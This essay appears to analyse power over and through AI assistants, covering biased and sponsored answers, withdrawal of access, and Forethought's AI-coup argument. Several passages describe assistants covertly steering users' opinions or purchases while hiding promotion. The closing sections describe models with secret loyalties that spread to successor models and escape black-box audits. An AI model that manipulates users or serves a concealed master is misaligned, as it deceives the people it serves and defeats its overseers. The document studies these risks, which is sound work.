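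Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that opinions shifted by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or an eighth of the scale's range. It also reports that opinions shifted even when people didn't accept the suggested text, that most people thought the suggestions were reasonable, and that warnings about possible bias made no meaningful difference. The article is a press summary, so the exact size of the shift is somewhat uncertain. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that such suggestions already appear in Gmail, Google Docs and social media, where people see them without seeking an opinion.

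In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, chat with a GPT-3.5 assistant that had a hidden liberal, conservative or neutral instruction. In one task, participants learned about obscure issues such as covenant marriage, a marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four public services and could revise their budget after talking to the assistant.

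Democrats who talked to the conservative assistant cut education's share of the budget by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal assistant raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut public safety's by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those in the neutral group. The study measured only immediate effects, after an average of about five messages.

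On the issues that liberals usually support, the neutral assistant moved members of both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal instruction did not increase the shift. A designer who aims for neutrality may therefore still shift opinion, and users have no unslanted version to compare the assistant with.

Among people with a slanted assistant, 54 percent recognised it as biased, which is barely better than guessing when each answer is counted as yes or no. Those who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, though the sample was too small to rule out a moderate difference. People who said they knew more about AI than most were perhaps slightly harder to influence, but only a few of the comparisons showed this.

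Warnings may do so little because the user still doesn't know what a fair answer would have been. If the pension company's customer learns that the assistant may favour the company, she has no other answer to turn to, and she may well rely on the one it gave her.

### Paid placement, and what an assistant leaves out

Payment had its clearest effect in a shopping experiment reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In the experiment, 2,012 American eBook readers chose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either a search page or an assistant that ran on one of five frontier models. The system marked a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so people who chose blindly would pick a sponsored one about 20 percent of the time.

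| How the system presented sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant told to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant told to promote them and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

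A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

Placing the books higher on the list made little difference. Telling the assistant to promote them raised the share of people who chose one from 26.8 to 61.2 percent, a power of 0.34 on Dahl's measure. Labels and a warning lowered that share by 5.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Hiding the promotion reduced the share more, because the assistant had to promote the books less forcefully, but it also roughly halved the detection score. An operator that wants to go unnoticed therefore has to give up some influence, although hidden promotion still had considerable influence in this experiment.

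Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those the assistant had steered kept theirs about as often as everyone else. This resembles Lukes's case of influence over what people want. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups whose assistant had promoted sponsored books.

The stakes were low, though, as in the puzzle and trivia experiments. Around two-thirds of participants in every group took the dollar, so most didn't care much about the book they had picked. The sponsored books were also chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the rest. In contrast, a company has more reason to pay for promotion when its fund is poor.

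The assistants seem to have promoted the sponsored books mainly by making the alternatives less appealing. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant added caveats to the others or described them briefly and flatly. This is only an association, because the researchers did not control when the models did this. Fisher and colleagues found something similar in the budget task, where the slanted assistants used mostly the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but emphasised different considerations, such as security or fairness.

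Selection and omission are the hardest kinds of influence for a user to notice, since every sentence she reads may be true. The pension customer would need another source to learn about the cheaper fund, while a researcher could test for this by asking the assistant paired questions about the two companies. Neither experiment tested omission alone, so its separate effect is unknown. The studies of political omissions in Chinese models didn't measure what users came to believe.

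Real advertising in assistants has so far looked more like ordinary ad placement. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on the free tier and the low-cost Go subscription. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI later announced pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand and repeated that answers remain independent of advertising. The ad appears at the bottom of the screen, much like an old web banner, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. In an example from eWeek's *The Ads Are Here* (2026), someone reading tips for a potluck dinner sees an ad for an enchilada kit.

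Search Engine Land reports that OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the user's question, their past chats and what ChatGPT has stored about them, and that advertisers don't receive full conversations. It also reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called advertising "a last resort" in 2024.

It is unclear whether users recognise these advertisements. OpenAI says that few people dismiss them and that trust hasn't suffered, but people also wouldn't dismiss an advertisement they mistook for part of the answer. The low detection score in the book experiment's labelled condition is discouraging, though there the assistant promoted the labelled books in its own words. If OpenAI keeps its answers independent of advertising, its advertisements are closer to the neutral placement that hardly affected choices. But *ChatGPT Shows Ads* reports that the company also plans to test more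 conversational advertisements, which could be much more effective if the assistant recommends the product.

### Adding up small shifts

An assistant's effect on public opinion depends on how many people use it and which way its rivals lean. Suppose three assistants have 60, 30 and 10 percent of users, and each moves its own users' opinion on some question by two points. Write s for an assistant's share and d for the shift it causes, positive in one direction and negative in the other. The average shift is

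s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + s₃d₃

If all three lean the same way, this is

0.6 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.0 points

If the largest leans against the other two, it is

0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 points

in the largest assistant's direction. Rivalry has cancelled four-fifths of the shift. It hasn't left users where they were, however, because the largest assistant's users have moved two points one way and everyone else has moved two points the other way.

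The largest operator also keeps most of the power. If it changes sides and joins the other two, average opinion moves 2.4 points, from 0.4 in one direction to 2.0 in the other. The smallest operator can move it only 0.4 points by changing sides. Rivals may also lean in the same direction, particularly if they run on the same developer's model.

These averages cover only people who use an assistant and ask about the subject. If half of adults use one and a fifth of those ask about this question, the average shift across all adults falls from 2.0 points to 0.2, or from 0.4 to 0.04. Two points per user is also a guess. It has some support, because 1.9 points of the AI's effect remained in the follow-up to the 2026 persuasion study, but that effect came from a deliberate attempt to persuade, and a mild slant might have a smaller one.

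### From a paid conversation to an election

None of these experiments measured votes in an election or showed that an assistant had changed the result of one. There are several reasons to expect weaker effects outside the laboratory.

The researchers paid people to have these conversations. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to hold long, demanding political discussions with an AI in their own time. Their participants could have left after two exchanges and still received their fee. They stayed for seven on average, but they had already set aside time for a study. This objection is weaker for slanted answers, because people can receive those when they ask an assistant their own questions. In Fisher and colleagues' study, about four-fifths of first messages on the obscure issues only asked what the issue was, and people ask assistants such questions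 every day.

The effects also fade, and how much that matters depends on the decision. A shopper who has bought the sponsored book has already given the seller what it wanted. An operator that wanted to influence an election could concentrate on the final weeks. Or it could repeat the influence. Suppose a user has one conversation a month, each adds two points, and 40 percent of the accumulated shift survives until the next. The shift just after each conversation would then level off at

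2 / (1 − 0.4) = 3.3 points

This assumes that the tenth conversation influences her as much as the first, which nobody has tested. She might tire of the argument or come to trust the assistant more.

Salvi and colleagues asked their participants not to look the books up online. Outside the laboratory, a shopper can read reviews, and a voter hears from relatives, newspapers and opposing campaigns. These other sources probably weaken an assistant's influence considerably, but some of it remained at the follow-up in the 2026 persuasion study, after participants had been exposed to all of them for five to ten months.

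Self-selection is harder to assess. The participants had all volunteered for online studies, and Fisher and colleagues excluded anyone who didn't identify with one of the two main parties. In ordinary life, people also choose their assistant. If conservatives mostly choose one that leans conservative, fewer of its users will disagree with it, and it may mainly strengthen existing opinions. Jakesch and colleagues found that people were more likely to accept suggestions that matched their own views.

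Slanted media have changed votes even though viewers chose to watch and had plenty of other sources. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan that the American television channel Fox News, launched in 1996, persuaded 3 to 8 percent of its viewers to vote Republican. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared towns where cable companies had added the channel by 2000 with towns where they hadn't, and found that the channel raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. But viewers were exposed for years to a channel with a great deal of political content, and critics could watch the same broadcasts and answer them.

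Even a very small effect could decide a close contest. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million. If 269 of his voters had chosen his opponent instead, he would have lost. The smallest shift in the calculation above was 0.04 points. If that meant 4 in 10,000 voters switched sides, about 2,400 people would have switched in Florida, roughly nine times as many as needed. This conversion is generous, because most people whose opinion shifts slightly still vote the same way.

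This argument applies to almost anything that affects votes. Rain or a confusing ballot paper can also decide an election that close, but we wouldn't normally say that the ballot's designer had power over the presidency. An operator differs because it could deliberately tilt its assistant's answers in every contest at once, at almost no extra cost and without knowing in advance which contests would be close. It couldn't choose which ones it won, so this power would be real but rather unreliable. Since polls often miss by several points, nobody could detect the tilt from the results, and an investigator would have to test the assistant itself.

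## Control over access: withdrawal, restricted versions and capabilities kept inside

Withdrawing an assistant requires neither secrecy nor skill, whereas an operator that biases its assistant's answers has to hide the bias and guess at its effect. Everyone notices a withdrawal within minutes. How much power the operator gains from being able to withdraw the assistant depends on what users would lose by switching to another one.

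### Power as the other side's dependence

The American sociologist Richard Emerson built a theory of power on such losses. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, made A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A:

P(A over B) = D(B on A)

B depends more on A the more B wants something A controls, and less the more easily B could get it elsewhere, taking into account what B would have to give up to do so. Emerson left the exact formula open because he thought it was an empirical question. He defined power as the amount of resistance A could overcome, so A can have power without ever making a demand. He also thought it meaningless to call someone powerful without saying over whom.

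For a business, money gives a rough measure of dependence. Suppose a firm earns 100 a day with system A. If A disappears, the firm earns 20 a day for three days while its staff rewrite their instructions and test another system, and 85 a day after that. Over an 18-day loss of access it earns

3 × 20 + 15 × 85 = 1,335

instead of 1,800, so it loses 465, or about 26 percent. More than half of the loss (240) comes from the three days of switching. The table shows how much depends on preparation.

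| The firm's position when access ends | Loss over 18 days | Share of normal earnings |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute, so it earns 20 a day throughout | 1,440 | 80% |
| Substitute ready after three days | 465 | 26% |
| Substitute ready after one day | 335 | 19% |
| Substitute already tested and running | 270 | 15% |

A fully prepared substitute saves the firm 195. If the firm puts the chance of such an interruption at 5 percent a year, preparing is worth about 10 a year, a tenth of one day's earnings. Many firms will sensibly choose not to prepare, which gives their suppliers more power over them.

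If the supplier threatens to leave for good, the quality of the substitute matters far more than the three bad days. The firm would lose 15 a day indefinitely, so it would probably accept a price rise that cost it 10 a day but not one that cost it 30.

The supplier also depends on the firm for its fees. Emerson described four ways for the weaker side to reduce an imbalance. The pension company, for instance, could decide that it doesn't much need an assistant, find a second model, become a customer the AI company would hate to lose, or bargain jointly with other deployers so that the AI company had nobody else to sell to. Emerson distinguished these from "cost reduction", in which the weaker side changes its values until the demands hurt less. A deployer that redesigns its product around whatever its supplier permits may stop noticing the restrictions while remaining just as dependent.

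### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The United States government restricted access to Fable 5 three days after its release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control directive received on 12 June required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

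The directive did not require a general shutdown (CADE, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, 2026). But it took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality (The Hacker News, *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls*, 2026). The company therefore switched off both models for all customers, including Americans.

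The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, which essentially involved asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and the company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a fair, transparent process based on technical facts.

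All of this comes from one side, a company that wanted its product back on sale. Anthropic's separate dispute with the defence department gave observers a reason to wonder about other motives, but the dispute is not evidence that there were any.

The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 back for selected government organisations, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, in a letter quoted by Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Public access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July, first on Anthropic's own platforms and later through cloud companies. The controls lasted 18 days, ending on 30 June, though Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts two weeks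 and other headlines say three.

Fable 5 was slightly different when it returned. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments. RANE's *Anthropic to restore access to Fable 5 AI model* (2026) adds that some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would fall back to the weaker Opus 4.8. This was presumably because a filter against the disputed jailbreak also catches requests from programmers to fix their own code. Some users complained that the model had got worse.

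The Commerce Department held most of the power in this case. Within hours, it got Anthropic to do something that Anthropic publicly opposed and would almost certainly not have done otherwise, so on Dahl's measure the department's power over that decision was close to 1. Anthropic had some power because it chose how to comply, and its choice took the models away from Americans whom the order didn't cover. It's hard to see what else Anthropic could have done with so little notice. The customers had no say. The government may also have depended somewhat on Anthropic, because government organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

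Customers probably didn't lose very much, although nobody seems to have measured the loss. Anthropic wrote that hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, but that figure only measures how many people could use it. Few firms can have rebuilt anything important around a model that was three days old. Every other Anthropic model kept working under the same account and contract, so most customers could return to Opus 4.8, in many cases the model they had used the week before. In terms of the worked example, switching took hours and the substitute was already tested. Organisations that used Mythos 5 for security work may have lost more, since no public model had equally few restrictions. An order that arrived a year after launch, or covered all of Anthropic's models, would have harmed customers far more.

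### The chokepoint effect

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) described this form of state power in *Weaponised interdependence*, before large language models became important. They observe that global networks tend to develop hubs, because new members prefer to connect where many others already have, and a service such as a payment system becomes more useful as more people join it. Companies build these hubs for efficiency and profit, but a government with authority over a hub can use it against people in other countries.

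Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use a network hub. In the panopticon effect, the state collects the information that passes through the hub. In the chokepoint effect, it limits or penalises others' use of the hub. Their main example of both is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 under European law, which seriously damaged Iran's foreign trade because banks had no comparable way of dealing with one another.

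The chokepoint effect can reach dealings in which neither party belongs to the state that gives the order. If a French hospital bought software from a French company that rented Fable 5, the American order stopped that service too. Ordinary market power is different in that it lets a country with many rich buyers threaten to shut foreign sellers out.

The state needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman argue that the United States could collect information from internet companies but could not make them cut other countries off, because it had no institution for doing so. For AI models, the Commerce Department found such an institution in export-control law. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls this an escalation in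 the use of export controls.

Fable 5 fits the theory less well as a hub than SWIFT does. SWIFT is nearly unavoidable because a bank has to use whatever other banks use. A programmer gets much the same help from an assistant whether or not anyone else uses it, and several companies sell something similar. Farrell and Newman exclude goods that have many suppliers and need no network from the theory. AI models are in between, because a few companies make the best ones and most of the rivals that a Western business would consider are also American. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The chokepoint is therefore more plausibly the American industry as a whole than any one model.

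The order was also clumsy, which limited its use, because citizens who are cut off along with foreigners will soon complain to their government. Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish users' nationality. If the companies build them, a later order could exclude foreigners alone. That would spare Americans, but it would also make such orders easier to use, and they would no longer affect the domestic customers who have the best chance of getting them reversed.

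### OpenAI and Cursor

Suppliers can also cut off access for reasons of their own. Cursor, a program for writing software, uses AI models from several companies, which makes it a deployer. SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for 60 billion dollars and completed the purchase in August. On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor.

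OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract let OpenAI cancel within a limited time after a change of owner. OpenAI proposed 12 November as the shutoff date, the longest notice the contract provided, and said it would give Cursor no new models in the meantime. It gave distrust as its reason, saying that Twitter, after Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

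OpenAI also sells Codex, a programming tool that competes with Cursor. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the withdrawal as turning access to models into a competitive instrument. The distrust and the commercial interest may both have played a part, and an outsider can't tell how much each mattered. In an earlier case, in June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the supply of its Claude models to Windsurf, a program similar to Cursor, with less than a week's notice. Press reports at the time said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf.

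Cursor seemed to depend little on OpenAI. Its co-founder Michael Truell said OpenAI's models handled about 5 percent of user traffic, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026). Moving that traffic to a substitute 15 percent less useful would have made Cursor's service less than 1 percent less useful overall. And 76 days is plenty of time to prepare a substitute. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered more computing power for Claude in Cursor, as one would hope from a competing supplier.

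Developers whose work relied on OpenAI's models would have lost more than the average. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists their options. They could have connected their own paid OpenAI accounts, but these wouldn't have worked with Cursor's autocomplete, background agents or automations. They could also have installed OpenAI's Codex extension inside Cursor, which would have moved them towards OpenAI's own product. Cursor would also have lost future models, and nobody could estimate that loss from past traffic. Truell said his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure.

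OpenAI did not cut off access in the end. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement that keeps its GPT-6 models in the product, by then renamed Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal includes stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their output. Neither company published the financial terms.

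Clubic repeats several guesses from TechCrunch about the reversal, including that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public and that SpaceX hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX 1.25 billion dollars a month for computing power. If such guesses are right, OpenAI needed SpaceX about as much as Cursor needed OpenAI, which would make the relationship balanced in Emerson's sense. But OpenAI may also have got the contract terms it wanted by threatening a withdrawal it never carried out. Outsiders haven't seen the terms, so they can't tell which side gave way.

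SpaceX could bargain because it is very large. A deployer the size of the pension company would have had the same 76 days at best, and would have had nothing to offer that OpenAI wanted.

### Stronger versions for selected customers

Besides withdrawing a system, a developer can withhold its strongest one from most users at the outset. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. It had also held back an earlier Mythos model from ordinary users because the model could find and exploit software flaws (Harvey, 2026, *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*). OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and OpenAI reserves the full capabilities for a small group of testers.

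The safety reason for restricting access is a good one, because the same model can help a defender repair a flaw or a criminal exploit it. If both get the model at the same time, the criminal needs to find only one unrepaired flaw, while the defender has to find and repair all of them and then persuade everyone to install the update. Giving defenders the model a few months earlier could prevent a great deal of damage. People outside the group benefit too, because a repaired operating system is safer for everyone who uses it.

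The head start also gives customers with early access an advantage over other customers. A large bank can secure its systems while a small one waits, and a security firm can sell a service that its competitors can't match. Neither has to do anything improper to gain this advantage. Whoever draws up the list decides which firms get it, and excluded firms can't easily show that they deserved a place, because the developer knows far more about the model than they do. The government also influenced the list in June, when it let only selected government organisations back onto Mythos 5.

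A developer could reduce this advantage without giving criminals the model by publishing its admission criteria, letting rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company, and setting a date by which it will either widen access or explain why it hasn't. Attackers might learn something from the criteria, but these steps would not otherwise make the restriction less effective against them.

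### Models that stay inside the developer

Developers have access to every new model before the public does. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so its staff had roughly seven months with a model that no competitor's product matched. In July 2025 the company announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it didn't plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months.

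Such delays have ordinary causes. Developers test for dangers, fix faults, and sometimes find a model too expensive to serve to millions of people. A rule requiring stricter safety testing would help protect the public from dangerous models, but it would also extend the time during which only the developer's staff can use them, unless it limited internal use as well. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, takes a small step towards such limits by requiring large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

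The most valuable internal use of a model is probably building the next one. If a model speeds up research, the developer that has it first pulls further ahead, and may keep doing so with each generation. Jeremy Howard raised this objection to the hidden limit on Fable 5. The size of the effect depends on how much the models speed up research, as opposed to writing code, and on whether competitors have equally good internal models. As long as several developers are roughly level, the advantage is mainly over everyone outside the industry.

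An internal model doesn't directly give anyone power over users, because users neither use it nor depend on it. A developer would have to use the model to gain something else, such as better trading decisions, knowledge of flaws in other people's software, or a lead that makes later customers more dependent. All of these are possible, but there is little evidence that any developer has used an internal model against outsiders. There would be little evidence even if one had, because outsiders can't see what staff ask a model that the company hasn't announced.

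### Several suppliers, open weights and public models

The cheapest protection against withdrawal is a second supplier. A cutoff was less of a threat to Cursor because its users could already choose other models from the same menu. A customer with two suppliers has to test every new prompt on both systems and may get a smaller discount from each. This arrangement protects well against a dispute with one company, but the request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 suggests that it protects less well against a government, because two American suppliers answer to the same Commerce Department. A customer abroad could add a supplier from a third country, but would then depend a little on that country's government too.

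Open weights go further, because an order like that of 12 June would not have affected copies already on machines outside the United States. People who worry about dangerous models object to open weights for the same reason. If Fable 5's weights had been open and the government had been right about the model, no one could have withdrawn it.

A user who has a copy of the model still needs hardware to run it. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than the 640 that a server with eight 80-gigabyte AI chips can hold. Most businesses would rent hardware of this size, and the company that rents it to them can switch it off. The designer can also decide not to publish the next version, and the user's copy then falls behind its competitors.

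Open models have so far trailed the best closed ones. Researchers measure the lag as the time between a closed model first reaching a benchmark score and an open model matching it. In late 2024, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the lag was about a year. In October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks, it found an average of about three months. The methods differ, so the two estimates don't necessarily show that the lag is shrinking, and newer models have since replaced those in both comparisons. Benchmarks may also overstate open models' abilities if their developers train with the tests in mind.

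How much a lag matters depends on the speed of progress. Suppose the best model lets a firm earn 30 percent more each year. A firm using a model three months behind then earns

1 / 1.3^0.25 ≈ 0.94

of what the best model would bring, a loss of 6 percent. With a model twelve months behind it earns 1 / 1.3 ≈ 0.77, a loss of 23 percent. At three months, most firms could leave a closed supplier without much pain, and the supplier would have to treat them accordingly. At twelve, many would put up with a good deal.

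These measurements compare open models with closed ones that the public can use, so they leave out the time a developer uses a model internally before releasing it. If open models are three months behind the best released model, and the company had used that model internally for seven months before release, then open models are about ten months behind what the company's staff can use. Open weights therefore do much more to reduce users' dependence on a supplier than to close the gap between the public and the developer's staff.

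Governments can also pay for models of their own. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its weights, training code and documentation of its data. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as R1, and was well behind the best commercial models of the time. Other public projects start from somebody else's weights. Singapore's national programme built one of its recent models on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is cheaper than training a model from scratch, and Alibaba can't withdraw the copy, but the new model may inherit omissions from Qwen that nobody in Singapore chose.

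A mediocre public model is most valuable when no better model is available. If the firm in the worked example lost every commercial supplier for 18 days and had no working alternative, it would lose 80 percent of its earnings. With an already tested public model that let it earn 60 a day, it would lose 40 percent. Having that fallback would weaken a foreign government's threat to cut off supply. However, the state that runs the public model gains the power to alter or withdraw it, unless that state also publishes the weights, as Switzerland did.

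## Hidden loyalties and the loss of human refusal

An operator or a government that wants to misuse its control over an AI system needs people to carry out its orders, and any of them may stall, resign or call a journalist. Armies and ministries depend on willing people in the same way, on a much larger scale. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this restraint and let a handful of people, or even one, seize a country. Their argument comes down to four premises:

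1. Seizing or keeping power over a country has required the cooperation of many people.
2. AI systems could do those people's work.
3. A few people could make the systems obey them, openly or in secret.
4. Nobody else would discover this, or stop it, in time.

The second premise concerns future AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons development, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought, the research organisation that describes this AI, wrote in April 2025 that existing systems fell far short of it, but noted that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

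### Why rulers have needed other people

A dictator needs willing people to guard the borders, collect taxes and run the power stations. Other large undertakings depend on willing people too. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. Leaders of such organisations have to persuade their staff that the work is at least acceptable.

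A coup needs active help from fewer people than one might expect. Davidson discusses this in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* (2014). Singh treats a military coup as a struggle over expectations. Few soldiers want to fight their comrades, so most side with whoever they think will win. If the plotters can convince the army that they have already won, they may need active help from only a small part of it. The first premise therefore needs correcting, because a coup takes active help from some people and acquiescence from most of the rest.

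Acquiescence to a coup can also end later. Davidson mentions a coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the country returned to more democratic government. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country could not function well without the people who objected.

Mature democracies have hardly ever had military coups, because their soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be. They are less secure against an executive coup, in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power. Davidson's fullest example is Venezuela, and he cites Hungary as a recent move in that direction. Officials matter a great deal in an executive coup, because a leader who wants to prosecute opponents selectively needs someone to prepare the cases.

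A simple calculation shows what refusal is worth. Suppose an illegal order needs a thousand people, and each has only a 1 percent chance of refusing in a way that exposes it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody exposes it is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

or about one in 23,000. If a thousand copies of one AI model do the work instead, and all respond to the order alike, the chance is 99 percent. Both figures are too tidy. Soldiers watch one another before deciding, as Singh stresses, and copies of a model may behave differently in different situations. But a plotter would clearly prefer to depend on one decision than on a thousand.

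### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

The first of Forethought's three risk factors is that AI systems might be openly loyal to the leader of an institution. In one of its scenarios, a government facing a hostile rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that, as commander-in-chief, he must be able to command them. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders but don't specify which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will obey an illegal order. The scenario doesn't require anyone to have planned a coup when the government bought the robots. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, and their authority makes their demands hard to reject.

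The second risk factor is a hidden loyalty, which Forethought calls a secret loyalty. An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its user but has a concealed disposition to serve somebody else. It is similar to a spy in a ministry, who may do excellent work for years because most of that work does not interest his real employer.

For the pension company, a hidden loyalty would be worse than a slanted system prompt. The company writes its own prompt and can read it, but if the model it rents were secretly loyal to the AI company's chief executive, there would be no instruction to find. Customers would still get good answers about transfers, and the loyalty might affect answers only when a user asked about a law that would restrain the AI company. Downloading the model wouldn't remove the loyalty.

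The third is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Developers already use new models before the public can, and Forethought expects access to narrow within companies as well. Executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored use for themselves, perhaps by arguing that it would make them more productive. Many researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but fewer would need them if AI did the research.

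These three factors can reinforce one another. An executive whose AI workforce openly obeys him could tell it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model. If he had exclusive access to advanced AI, he would have better tools than the people checking his work. A model secretly loyal to him could give his opponents slightly worse advice than it gave him.

### How a hidden loyalty could spread

Forethought's main concern is AI that helps build more AI. If a developer's internal systems had a hidden loyalty, they could pass it on to the models they helped train, and those models could pass it on again. Customers would test only the last model in the chain. An army might examine a new system carefully when buying it and still be too late, because the loyalty had entered several generations earlier, inside a company the army had no reason to inspect.

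From there, ordinary sales would spread the loyalty to every tax office, bank or newspaper that used the model. Forethought concentrates on armies, but 80,000 Hours gives a fictional example without soldiers. A council of officials and executives oversees American AI development using systems that all come from one company. The systems draft proposals, assess options and advise members, always slightly favouring the company's interests, and a plan to block the company's merger is quietly dropped.

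Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that outside questioning mostly failed to reveal a narrow loyalty planted in research models, while checking the training data worked better. Neither they nor Forethought nor 80,000 Hours reports a hidden loyalty in any deployed system. Hidden loyalties are meant to escape notice, so the absence of known cases is less reassuring than it would be for price rises or withdrawals. But that absence is not evidence that somebody has hidden one well.

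### Objections to the premises, and the replies

The first objection is that AI systems are too unreliable to trust with a coup. Davidson largely agreed at the time of the interview. He called the personalities of current models somewhat haphazard and thought a company would struggle to get away with a hidden loyalty. Forethought likewise wrote in 2025 that planting one in a prominent model would take a lot of technical work and that somebody would probably notice. It replies that both obstacles should shrink as AI takes over more of the research, and that safeguards take years to prepare. That is reasonable, but it means the argument rests on a forecast, and better AI may also make loyalties easier to detect. Forethought concedes that it doesn't know whether planting loyalties or detecting them will improve faster.

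Rival developers are a more familiar check, since companies with roughly equal systems can help examine each other's products. Davidson thinks two independent developers would provide much of this protection, but worries that one might pull far ahead. Forethought gives three reasons to expect fewer leading developers: rising costs, a possible runaway advantage for whoever first automates AI research, and governments merging projects for security. Akimitsu's low concentration index for frontier developers in 2025 suggests that the field hasn't consolidated yet, though the index doesn't measure how far ahead the leader is.

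Rival AI systems are also less useful against an AI that is openly loyal to one person. A president who controls the army's robots can decide which software they run, and his opponents can't install their own, however good it is.

An AI company attempting a coup would have no tanks of its own, and the police could cut the electricity to its data centres. Davidson knows of no weapons manufacturer that has staged a coup. He reasons that a manufacturer would need trained soldiers to operate the weapons and other manufacturers to conspire with it. Autonomous weapons could remove the need for soldiers, and dependence on a single AI developer could remove the need for co-conspirators.

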